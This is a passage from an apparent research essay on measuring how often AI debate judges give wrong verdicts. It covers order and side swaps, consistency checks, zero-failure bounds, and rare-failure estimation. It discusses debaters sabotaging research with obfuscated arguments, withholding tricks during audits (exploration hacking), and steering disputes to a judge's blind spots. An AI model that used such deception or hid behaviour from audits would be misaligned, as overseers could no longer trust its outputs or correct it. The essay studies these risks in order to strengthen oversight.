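Some safety properties scale more smoothly than others. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews earlier findings and reports smooth laws relating a model's over-exploitation of a learned reward to the size of the model that supplies the reward. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, larger models were easier to break in some studies and harder in others, while in others size made no difference. Debaters who learn a judge's weaknesses are doing something close to over-exploiting a reward, which gives some reason to expect smooth curves for debate.

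Predicting held-out levels is the most direct check, but it can easily be too lenient. In the invented example, researchers might fit the curves to the gaps of 100 and 200 and predict the error rate at 300. The three curves predict 7.7%, 7.8% and 8.0%, and the measured rate is 8% with a margin of error of 1.7 points. All three therefore pass, even though their predictions for a gap of 600 differ by as much as 32 points.

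A stricter test holds out levels that are proportionally as far from the fitted data as the target is. To justify projecting from a gap of 300 to one of 600, researchers could fit the curve to gaps up to 150 and predict the rate at 300. They should also write down the prediction before measuring, as *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* did in a small blind test with AI judges. Passing several such tests would be good evidence that the curve has the right shape, but poor evidence against a threshold beyond the tested levels, because the tests can only use questions with known answers and debaters that exist today.

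### Studying the mechanism on small problems

Extrapolation is better justified when researchers study how the failure arises instead of only counting errors. On small problems, they can run Buhl and colleagues' process *M* in full and count the false steps that a debate misses. If the number of questions grows twelvefold with each level, as in the earlier example, a problem two levels deep has 144 endpoints, and one four levels deep has 20,736.

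Suppose the honest debater has a 90% chance of choosing the right branch at each level. The false step would then go unnoticed in 19% of debates with two levels, 27% with three and 34% with four. If the measured rates match, the researchers can explain the shape of their curve and use the same explanation to predict a rate of 65% at ten levels. If the rate at four levels were 45%, they would know that finding the flaw gets harder with depth and that 65% is too low. They would still have to assume that nothing new happens between four levels and ten.

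Debates about the product of two primes, where only the researchers know the factors, allow a similar test of the threshold. Researchers can start with numbers small enough for the debaters to factor and move up to numbers they can't, so the data cover both sides of the threshold. They can see at what size the honest debater can no longer point to the false claim, whether judges then start to accept it, and how quickly the error rate climbs.

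Researchers could also measure the two abilities that determine whether an obfuscated argument succeeds: how long an argument a dishonest debater can build before spot checks reveal false steps, and how long an argument an honest opponent can search and still find the flaw. Suppose that over three generations of models, the first length grows from 20 steps to 60 to 180, and the second from 100 to 150 to 225. No obfuscated argument would succeed in these generations, so the error rates would not reveal the growing risk. But if both trends continued, the fourth generation could build arguments of 540 steps and search only about 340, so obfuscated arguments could begin to succeed.

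## Swapping sides and repeating the debate

Nearly all the estimates so far need the true answers to at least some questions. Developers can also repeat a debate and see whether the verdict changes. They don't need to know the true answer to do this, so they can do it on the questions they care about.

Researchers can vary a debate in three ways. In an order swap, the judge reads the same speeches, but with the other debater's first. In a side swap, the debaters trade answers and hold a new debate, so the copy of the model that defended "yes" now defends "no". In a repeat, the debaters hold a new debate with the same setup, and the speeches differ only because language models choose their words partly at random.

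None of these changes affects which answer is true, so a judge who tracks the truth would pick the same answer every time. A changed verdict, or flip, after an order swap means that either position influenced the judge or the judge's verdicts vary by chance. Showing the judge the same transcript twice in the same order reveals how much they vary. A flip after a side swap between different models may mean that one debater is more skilled. Copies of one model are equally skilled, so swapping their sides is little more than repeating the debate with the names exchanged. A flip after a repeat means that the outcome depended on which arguments happened to come up.

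### A minimum but no useful maximum

Suppose each question has two possible answers, exactly one of them right, and the judge gives two verdicts on it. If the verdicts disagree, exactly one is wrong. If they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Over many questions, this gives:

error rate = *d*/2 + *b*

Here *d* is the share of questions on which the verdict flips, and *b* is the share on which both verdicts are wrong. Developers can measure *d* but not *b*. Since *b* can't be negative, the error rate is at least *d*/2.

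For example, developers might debate 1,000 questions both ways and see 120 flips. That means at least 120 of the 2,000 verdicts are wrong, a minimum error rate of 6%. The other 880 questions each have two matching verdicts. The error rate is 6% if all of those verdicts are right and 94% if all are wrong, which would add 1,760 errors. With no flips, the range would be wider, from 0% to 100%. Debating more questions would make the minimum more precise (with 1,000, it could be from about 5% to 7%) but would not lower the maximum.

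The minimum applies to the average of the two runs. If developers swap the order only as a test and rely on verdicts from the original order, all 120 errors might be in the swapped run. Repeating the debate avoids this problem because both runs use the same setup.

The more often the judge repeats an error after the swap, the further the minimum falls below the true error rate. If every verdict has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the verdict will flip on 9.5% of questions, and the minimum will be 4.75%, close to the true 5%. If the judge is instead wrong both times on the same 5% of questions, no verdicts will flip, and the minimum will be zero.

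Repeating the debate more than twice slightly raises the lower bound on the judge's error rate. If ten verdicts on a question split seven to three, at least three are wrong. For a question on which the judge errs 30% of the time, two verdicts give a lower bound of 21% on average, and a large number would give nearly 30%. But the bound would also be only about 30% if the judge erred 70% of the time, because the split doesn't show whether the majority is right.

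With three or more possible answers, two verdicts that disagree may both be wrong, so the minimum error rate still holds but the maximum is always 100%. If a proposer writes its own answer, it may write a different one when the debate is repeated, and accepting one and rejecting the other is not a contradiction. Developers would therefore have to keep the proposed answer fixed and repeat only the criticism and the verdict.

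### What obfuscated arguments do to the minimum

Suppose the dishonest debater has an obfuscated argument on 100 of 1,000 questions, and the judge is always right on the other 900. The result of an order swap depends on what the judge does when nobody can find the flaw in the obfuscated argument.

| What the judge does | Questions that flip | Minimum error rate | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
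| Guesses | About 50 | 2.5% | 5% |
| Sides with whoever speaks last | 100 | 5% | 5% |
| Trusts the argument | 0 | 0% | 10% |

The judge with the most errors looks the best. OpenAI's physics debates also used the rule of trusting the argument. A side swap would not expose the problem, because whichever copy defends the false answer can build the same kind of argument. Training might also push debaters towards the bottom row, so the number of flips could fall as the error rate rose.

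### Speaking first and speaking last

In many debate experiments, both debaters write their speeches for each round at the same time. In a sequential debate, the second speaker sees the first one's latest speech before replying and also gets the last word. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats. Four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged them.

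In sequential debates, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models, by far more than chance would explain. Researchers can't swap the speeches in such a debate, because the second speaker's replies would come before the claims they answer. Carro and colleagues instead reran these debates with the other model opening, which changes the speeches as well as their order. For their 2026 experiments with human judges, they chose simultaneous debates, whose speeches they could swap.

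Liu and colleagues found the opposite effect in their detective debates. People picked the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing that suspect spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. In the debates without planted manipulation, the gap was wider, at 75% against 32%. If order alone caused that gap, at least 43% of verdicts would flip when the order was swapped, which would prove an error rate of at least 21.5%. The actual error rate, averaged over the two orders, would be 46.5%. The wider gap comes from only 72 people and four debates, so differences between the stories may explain some of it. But the two studies suggest that developers can't apply a standard correction for order and have to test their own judge in their own format.

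Order can also strongly affect AI judges' verdicts in legal cases. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. A judge that tossed a coin would change the winner about 50% of the time. If every case had one right outcome, the models with the lowest and highest rates of change would be wrong at least about 6% and 29% of the time, respectively.

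The choice of test questions also affects the result. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) checked an AI judge for position bias by having it compare two models of clearly different quality, and found none. It cautions that the check could have missed a small effect, because position bias is strongest when two answers are nearly equal in quality. Swapping the order in easy debates could therefore miss most of the bias.

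### When both copies hold the same belief

Before their 2025 debates, Carro and colleagues measured each model's prior position on every scenario by asking about it five times, then again in different words. They dropped the scenarios on which any model was inconsistent. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their prior position.

Debaters argue better for answers they believe, which helps the judge reach the right verdict when those beliefs are true. But if both debaters are copies of one model and believe the same false answer, whichever copy defends that answer will argue better. After a side swap, the other copy defends the false answer with the same advantage, so the judge may choose it both times. Carro and colleagues could not measure how often this happens because their questions had no right answers.

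Rating the arguments also would not reveal which side the debaters believe. When GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model for opposite positions, it rated the ones that contradicted the model's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The judge in the debates had tended to favor the side the model believed.

Side swaps are more informative when the debaters differ in skill. OpenAI's o3 won 80% of its simultaneous debates against Gemini 2.0 Flash. If a judge sided with the stronger debater 80% of the time no matter which answer it defended, the verdict would flip in 68% of side swaps. Since one of the two verdicts must be wrong in each flip, this would prove an error rate of at least 34%, while the true rate would be 50%.

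In the 2025 study's simultaneous debates, an average of 84.5% of the judge's 24 verdicts on a scenario favoured the same position. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior opinions explain much of this consistency. A judge that ignored the debates and always voted for what it already believed would never change its verdict, so its minimum error rate would be zero.

### How often steady verdicts are wrong

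Researchers can estimate *b* on questions with known answers, and the results suggest it is often much larger than *d*/2. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four AI judges that chose the better of two answers without any debate. When a verdict stayed the same after the answers were swapped, it matched the reference answer 60% to 69% of the time, depending on the judge. When the verdict changed, the original one matched 47% to 51% of the time, about as often as a random guess would.

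Flips were therefore a useful warning, but 31% to 40% of the steady verdicts were wrong too. If a fifth of the questions flip and 35% of the steady verdicts are wrong, the flips imply a minimum error rate of 10%, but the true rate is 10% + 0.8 × 35%, or 38%. Throwing out every question that flipped would only lower it to 35%.

Repeated answers from one model can be even more consistent and no more accurate. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students collected by asking models each question 50 times. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, an average of 89% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed. The disagreement shows only that at least 11% of its answers were wrong, but its most common answer was wrong on 52% of the questions. Even when at least 80% of its answers agreed, the most common one was wrong 48%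 of the time.

These mistakes recurred across batches. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 gave every student who asked mostly wrong answers, with high agreement. Ding notes that some GPQA questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, which may explain part of this result.

Swapping the order can reveal errors that repetition misses. Ding asked GPT-4.1-mini 48 of the questions again with the four options in different orders. The top answer was the same in every order for only 35% of the questions, so some of the model's consistency came from a preference for certain positions. Its accuracy appeared to fall from 50% to 29% when the options moved, though the sample was too small to be sure. Ding's models answered questions directly and did not judge debates, so these figures only illustrate how much consistency and accuracy can differ.

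### Checks that link different questions

Repeating a debate is one case of a more general method. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked how people could find mistakes in a model that is better than they are in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. People can't check such a model's answers directly, but they may know that the right answers to several questions must be consistent with each other. If the model's answers are inconsistent, at least one is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

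Fluri and colleagues tested whether Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any person, gives equivalent positions the same score. Its scores run from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns, where castling is no longer possible, can't change who is winning. Yet on 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, the program's scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25. Letting it search eight times as many positions reduced inconsistencies only three- to sevenfold. In another test, GPT-3.5 sometimes denied a suspect bail, then granted it when the researchers added crimes to the suspect's record.

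Developers could apply such rules to debate. In the earlier example of counting the primes below a million, they could hold one debate about the total and one about each half of the range. If the counts the judge accepts for the two halves don't sum to the total it accepts, at least one verdict is wrong. If this happens for a share *v* of such sets of three, the error rate over those debates is at least *v*/3. A rule like this can expose an error that recurs every time the same question comes up, because it compares verdicts on different questions.

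Swapping sides and repeating the debate can't put an upper limit on the rate of unnoticed wrong verdicts, because false verdicts can be consistent with each other. For example, a judge might wrongly accept a method of measurement and then accept every result that follows from it. Fluri and colleagues present consistency checks as a way to find a model's mistakes, not to certify that it makes none.

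They also searched for positions on which the chess program would contradict itself, and found up to nine times as many failures as with random positions. Such a search is useful for finding a judge's weak points, but its failure rate could be higher than the rate on ordinary questions. To estimate the ordinary rate, developers need a random sample of the questions they care about.

### Asking a different model

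A different model might avoid a mistake that one model keeps making. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how often models share errors. On one set of four-option questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

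In a debate between two answers, any two wrong verdicts agree, so the number of unnoticed errors depends on how often the models are wrong about the same questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the effect of this overlap. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

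Choosing more different models should help somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by testing how much one model's writing helped a compression program shorten another's. They then measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten sets of questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the least similar 0.086, which is about half as much overlap but still more than chance.

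Judges also need to vote without seeing each other's verdicts. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) tested panels of AI judges who could see how the others had voted. Of the 270 verdicts that changed when there was a clear majority, 260 moved towards that majority. Carro and colleagues (2026) found that, on panels made up of a single AI model, outnumbered judges who began with the right answer gave it up more often than those who began with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed when the panels mixed different models. When judges agree after a discussion like this, we learn little about how many would have reached the verdict alone.

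### Requiring a paper to pass every time

The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues relies on repeated debates. Before developers use a research paper from the closed datacentre, they train a version of the model to check it. The checker holds *n* debates on questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims, and developers use the paper only if it passes all *n* debates.

Suppose a false paper has a 20% chance of passing one debate. If the debates are independent, its chance of passing five is 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000. But the 20% could be an average over two kinds of paper. Perhaps 10% of false papers contain a flaw that no debate will reveal, and the rest pass each debate 11% of the time. The table compares the two cases.

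| Debates the paper must pass | Independent debates | 10% of false papers always pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

In the second case, the rule halves the number of false papers that get through, and almost all of that gain comes from the second debate. Adding more debates would never bring the figure below 10%.

The rule also leads developers to reject some sound papers. If a sound paper has an independent 5% chance of failing each debate, 23% of sound papers will fail at least one debate in five. If repeated debates about a paper tend to reach the same verdict, sound papers are more likely to survive, but so are false ones.

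Buhl and colleagues recognise that their argument depends on errors not recurring. They say a system trying to sabotage research would need a false paper whose flaws would "very robustly" escape detection, and they hope to rule this out by analysing possible attacks. An obfuscated argument is an obvious candidate for such an attack, since its flaw is equally hard to find in every debate. If prover-estimator debate makes such arguments lose, the repeated debates would mainly have to catch other errors.

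For the training stage, Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random errors to even out and worry only about systematic ones. Likewise, running *n* debates removes random errors but leaves systematic ones.

Developers can test how often errors recur across debates by running the rule on papers with planted flaws. Suppose they plant flaws in 200 papers, hold five debates on each, and find that 20% of the debates end in a pass. If the debates were independent, almost certainly none of the papers would pass all five. If 20 papers did, about 10% of the flaws would be ones that the debates hardly ever catch, and holding ten debates instead of five would make little difference. The result would apply only to the kinds of flaws that developers had thought to plant.

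## Upper bounds when no failure has been seen

Repeating a debate can give only a lower bound on the error rate, but checking verdicts against the true answers can also give an upper bound, even when every verdict checked is right.

If a company checks 300 verdicts and finds no errors, the observed error rate is 0%. But a judge that is wrong once in 1,000 debates would produce the same record about three times in four. Developers need to know how high the true error rate could be before such a record would be surprising.

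If each verdict has the same independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance that *n* verdicts are all right is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*.

| Checked debates, all right | Exact 95% bound | 3/*n* |
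|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this problem to doctors in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use the 3/*n* shortcut when they read that an operation caused no complications in a group of more than 30 patients.

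The bound means that if the error rate were 1% or higher, 299 debates would all be free of failures at most 5% of the time. This is different from saying that the error rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%.

The same reasoning works after a few errors. The bound is the error rate at which the binomial probability of seeing that many errors or fewer is 5%. To bound the rate at 1%, a developer needs 299 debates with no errors, 473 with one, 628 with two or 773 with three. These bounds are one-sided, but the interval given earlier for one error in 90 verdicts had 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit was 6.0% instead of 5.2%.

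Developers must also count every batch they test. Suppose the true error rate is 1%, and each time a developer finds an error, they make a small change that doesn't help and test 299 new debates. Each batch has a 5% chance of having no errors, so there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten batches will have none. Reporting only that batch would make the protocol look better than it is.

### When the check misses some errors

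The calculation so far assumes that the check would have exposed every wrong verdict. If it finds only a share *s* of them, then the chance that a verdict is wrong and the check reveals it is *p* × *s*. A clean record bounds this product at about 3/*n*, so the bound on the error rate itself is:

*p* ≤ 3/(*n* × *s*), approximately

| Share of wrong verdicts the check finds | Bound after 3,000 clean debates | Clean debates needed for a 1% bound |
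|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 299 |
| 50% | 0.2% | about 600 |
| 10% | 1% | about 3,000 |
| 1% | 10% | about 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 100% | about 300,000 |

Developers can estimate *s* by planting flaws, but that estimate is uncertain too. If a check finds 16 of 20 planted flaws (80%), the 95% lower limit on *s* is 60%. With *s* at 60%, the bound after 3,000 clean debates is about 0.17%. The calculation now uses two limits, each of which could be wrong 5% of the time, so the developer can claim only about 90% confidence in the result.

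If *s* is unknown, there is no bound. The check found no defects in the batch of 100 coffee-order conversations described earlier, which would have given a bound of 3% if the check were perfect, but the batch contained 23 defects.

A single average for *s* can also mislead. Suppose a check finds 90% of ordinary oversights but never recognises an obfuscated argument. If it flags nothing in 3,000 debates, a developer can conclude that ordinary oversights decide at most about 0.11% of debates, but has no upper bound on the share decided by obfuscated arguments.

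False alarms cause the opposite problem. If an auditor wrongly faults 1% of correct verdicts, an audit of 299 debates will report no errors only 5% of the time, even if every verdict is correct.

Debaters could also deliberately avoid causing errors during an audit. Buhl and colleagues discuss exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a high-reward strategy so that training does not reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. If a debater withheld obfuscated arguments during an audit, even a perfect check would find no errors. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that a model is not exploration hacking, but say that nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees.

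### Questions from somewhere else

The bound applies only to the distribution from which the auditors drew their questions. If no question is more than *k* times as common in actual debates as in the audit, the bound for actual debates is *k* times as high, as with Irving's ε. After 3,000 audited debates with no failures, it would be 1% for *k* = 10 and a useless 100% for *k* = 1,000.

When an adversary chooses the questions, nothing limits *k*. Suppose a judge is always wrong about one unusual kind of question, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of the questions people ask. An audit of 3,000 random questions would have a 74% chance of including none of them. A debater that learned to steer every dispute towards that kind of question would then win every debate it should lose, even though the audit had found no errors.

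The record also applies only to the audited version of the debaters and the judge. Buhl and colleagues' plan relies on continued training during deployment, so a clean audit doesn't strictly bound the error rate of the system after later training. Developers would have to repeat the audit or argue that the training changed the system too little to matter.

### Debates that fail together

A judge with a blind spot can be wrong about many questions for the same reason. The bound still holds if auditors draw questions independently from the right distribution, because each draw then has the same chance of landing in the blind spot.

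The bound is higher when the auditors draw questions in groups whose debates tend to go wrong together. Suppose they hold 30 debates about each of 100 research papers, and a misleading paper would cause all 30 of its debates to go wrong. Even if none of the 3,000 debates goes wrong, the auditors have only 100 independent observations, so the bound is 3%, not 0.1%.

Debates about one paper might be only partly linked. For such cases, survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* as a rule of thumb, where *m* is the size of each group and *r* is the correlation between members of a group. With 30 debates per paper and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 debates are equivalent to about 194 independent debates, which gives a bound of about 1.5%.

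A record with no failures gives no information about this correlation, because there are no errors to check for clustering. Developers have to estimate it from other debates that did go wrong, or cautiously assume that each paper counts once.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Engineers met these limits in software for aircraft and other systems whose failure can kill people. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini observed that the dependability required of critical software is often near or beyond the state of the art, and that developers do not usually demonstrate rigorously that they have achieved it.

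*"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011) identifies the immediate trigger for the original paper as a requirement that some safety-critical systems have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take 342 years, and every copy would need to face realistic conditions throughout.

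Others in the field reached similar conclusions. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, wrote that it was still impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before the software went into operation. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, called the levels anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software in its most demanding category, but notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

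Debate may not need to be as reliable as an aircraft, since an error rate of 1% might be acceptable in a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions can do much damage. But auditors who check debates about safety research lack two advantages of software engineers, who can often tell at once that a program has failed and can test it automatically for thousands of hours.

### Starting from a stated prior

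Researchers can also use a clean record in a Bayesian analysis. They start with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible error rates, and revise it after seeing the data.

Choosing a prior to express ignorance is hard because different priors can give different estimates from the same data. A uniform prior treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 300 debates with no observed failures, it gives a 95% upper bound of 1.0% and an average estimate of 0.33%. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. For the same debates, it gives an upper bound of 0.64% and an average estimate of 0.17%.

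*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a prior that states what people know. It also warns that using 95% bounds in later calculations to be cautious can backfire, and concludes that "It is better to be candid than conservative".

For debate, developers could be candid by saying how likely they think a hidden trick is. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the debaters have learned a trick that makes 5% of verdicts wrong, and that 0.1% are wrong without it. After 60 clean debates, meaning debates where auditors find no wrong verdict, the chance that the trick exists falls to 1.2%. If the trick would make only 0.5% of verdicts wrong, the same 60 debates lower its chance only to 16%. If the auditors can't recognise the trick's effects, the chance stays at 20% however many clean debates there are. Stating the prior lets readers see that the estimate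 in this last case is still the developer's starting guess, which they may think is too low.

If every error rate was equally likely at the start, then after *n* debates with no errors, the chance that the next *m* also have none is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 3,000 debates with no errors, that chance is 91% for the next 300, 50% for the next 3,000, and 9% for the next 30,000, so a clean test is weak evidence that a deployment ten times as long will have no errors.

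Combining several bounds can also make an estimate too cautious, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose a company has 300 clean debates in each of ten equally common subjects. Each subject has a bound of 1%, so the average of the bounds is also 1%. But the 3,000 clean debates together bound the overall rate at 0.1%. The average is ten times as high because it assumes that all ten subjects are at their worst plausible rates at once.

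### Forecasting failures from near misses

Counting only errors leaves out near misses, where the verdict was right but came close to being wrong. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used near misses to predict failures that had not yet happened.

Researchers measured the chance that a given query would make a model produce a harmful output. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to make chlorine gas nearly every time but give a useful answer once in 1,000 tries. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably with the number of queries, *n*. Its negative logarithm tends to shrink as a power of *n*.

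For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries succeeds 0.1% of the time and the worst of 1,000 succeeds 1% of the time. The negative natural logarithm of the success rate has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will succeed about 4.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%.

Jones and colleagues fitted their curve to the ten highest probabilities in each test set. They mainly tested requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries, was too low 72% of the time. But the first method's average error was a factor of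 about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off.

The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as later queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users or adversaries change their behaviour. They also tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as in the test set, because checking forecasts for billions of queries would cost too much.

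The equivalent for debate would be to hold many debates on each question and measure how often the verdict is wrong. A question on which the judge errs in 5 of 100 debates is a near miss that a single debate would probably not reveal. Researchers would still need to know the true answers. The method would also not help on questions where an obfuscated argument either always works or is beyond the current debaters, because there would be no intermediate probabilities to extrapolate from.

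### Making rare failures common, then correcting for it

Researchers can also use importance sampling, in which they change the model so that the failure happens often, then weight each result by how much less likely it was under the original model. Suppose a harmful output appears in 100 of 1,000 samples from the changed model, and each of those outputs was 100,000 times less likely under the original. The estimated rate for the original is 10% divided by 100,000, or one in a million.

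*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) did this by altering the model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. With 1,000 samples per request, its estimates approached brute-force results faster than ordinary sampling did. In tests on flattery and invented facts, the advantage grew as the behaviour became rarer.

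To use this method on debate, researchers would need a debater that produces the failure often and a way to recognise the failure. They could train a debater to build obfuscated arguments, then calculate how likely the ordinary debater would be to write the same speeches. If the trained debater used only some of the arguments that can mislead the judge, the estimate could be far too low.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, has looked for methods that don't need examples of the failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often small language models would choose a particular word fragment on random inputs. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured these probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times, then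 gave each method only 65,536 runs.

Two of their methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that produced the fragment. A third recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, split each record into two parts, and recombined the parts as though they were independent. This turned 65,536 records into over four billion artificial ones, some of which produced the fragment even though no real input had. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

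Wu and Hilton remain interested in the third method because searching can fail even when estimating is easy. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, or scrambled code, of its input. It is infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen code, but treating the codes as random gives a good estimate of how often the chosen one appears. Obfuscated arguments pose a similar problem. An auditor of debate needs a method that estimates how often their flaws occur without finding one, but nobody has such a method.

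The methods are also less reliable than the ranking suggests. Importance sampling often found no suitable input for the rarest fragments and gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which developers would not have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods without this adjustment and added a new one, which had the least bias but whose errors varied more between fragments. Wu and Hilton's recombination method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest fragments, so it did better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily.

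Parulekar and Liu warn that their estimates are not certified bounds. Even their reference values are imprecise, since a one-in-a-billion fragment would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. All their evidence comes from models with one to four layers.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from the Alignment Research Center, describes a method that needs no runs. It calculates how a network's layers transform the whole distribution of inputs. With the same amount of computation as 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with an error under 30%. Ordinary sampling would almost always have returned zero. But the networks were simple, with random weights, and the inputs followed a known distribution. Wu and colleagues say that trained networks remain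 a key challenge.

None of these researchers applied their methods to debate. A debate involves several long speeches and a judge, whereas Wu and Hilton studied a single word fragment. All the methods also need a definition of failure that a computer can check. Wu and Hilton suggest that the definition could rely on another model, such as counting code as buggy if GPT-4 labels it buggy. In debate, a verdict would count as wrong if a second AI judge labelled it wrong. The estimate would then leave out every error the second judge missed, even if the method could estimate the probability of very rare events.

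### Audits for error rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000

The table shows how many independent, randomly chosen verdicts auditors would have to check to bound the error rate at two levels with 95% confidence.

| Tolerable error rate | No errors found | One error found | No errors found, but the check catches only half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | about 600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 59,900 |

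A protocol whose error rate is below the tolerable rate can still fail the audit. If the true error rate is 1 in 200, half the tolerable rate of 1 in 100, the protocol will pass an audit of 299 verdicts that allows no errors only 22% of the time. If the auditors decide beforehand to check 773 verdicts and allow up to three errors, it will pass 46% of the time.

The time an audit takes depends on how long each verdict takes to check. Buhl and colleagues expect the research tasks in their sketch to involve 5 to 15 days of human work each. If auditors had to redo every task to check its verdict, an audit of 299 verdicts would take one person about 7 to 20 years, at 220 working days a year. An audit of 29,956 would take about 680 to 2,040 years.

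## Combining estimates that share assumptions

An audit can cover only verdicts that somebody can check. Developers who want one error rate for all their questions therefore have to combine estimates from several methods and decide what to assume about the questions that no method covers.

### Three groups of questions

Suppose a program can check the answers to 50% of a developer's questions, experts can check another 30%, and nobody can check the remaining 20%. Debate's measured error rate is 2% in the first group and 6% in the second. If *u* is the unknown rate in the third group, then:

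overall error rate = 0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 6% + 0.2 × *u* = 2.8% + 0.2*u*

Since *u* could be anything from 0% to 100%, the overall rate lies between 2.8% and 22.8%. The range is 20 points wide because 20% of the questions can't be checked. Checking more verdicts in the first two groups would make the 2% and 6% estimates more precise but would not narrow the range.

The developer might assume that debate is wrong at most twice as often on the uncheckable questions as on the ones experts can check. That limits *u* to 12% and lowers the upper end of the range from 22.8% to 5.2%. The whole 17.6-point reduction comes from the assumption, because the developer has collected no new data.

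Economists call this situation partial identification, meaning that the data and assumptions confine a quantity to a range without fixing its value. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, reviews the approach, which he has developed since 1989. He starts with the range that follows from the data alone, then adds assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows it. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), narrowing the range without new assumptions requires a different and better kind of data. For debate, that would mean finding a way to check some of the questions that currently can't be checked.

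A common shortcut is to assume that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. In this example, that would give an error rate of 2.8 / 0.8, or 3.5%. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible unless the cases went missing by chance, which is not how questions become uncheckable.

### How much worse the unchecked questions could be

The developer can show what different limits on *u* would imply instead of defending one. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) does this for COVID-19, giving upper limits on prevalence under increasingly tight restrictions on how selective testing was. The table does the same for the debate example.

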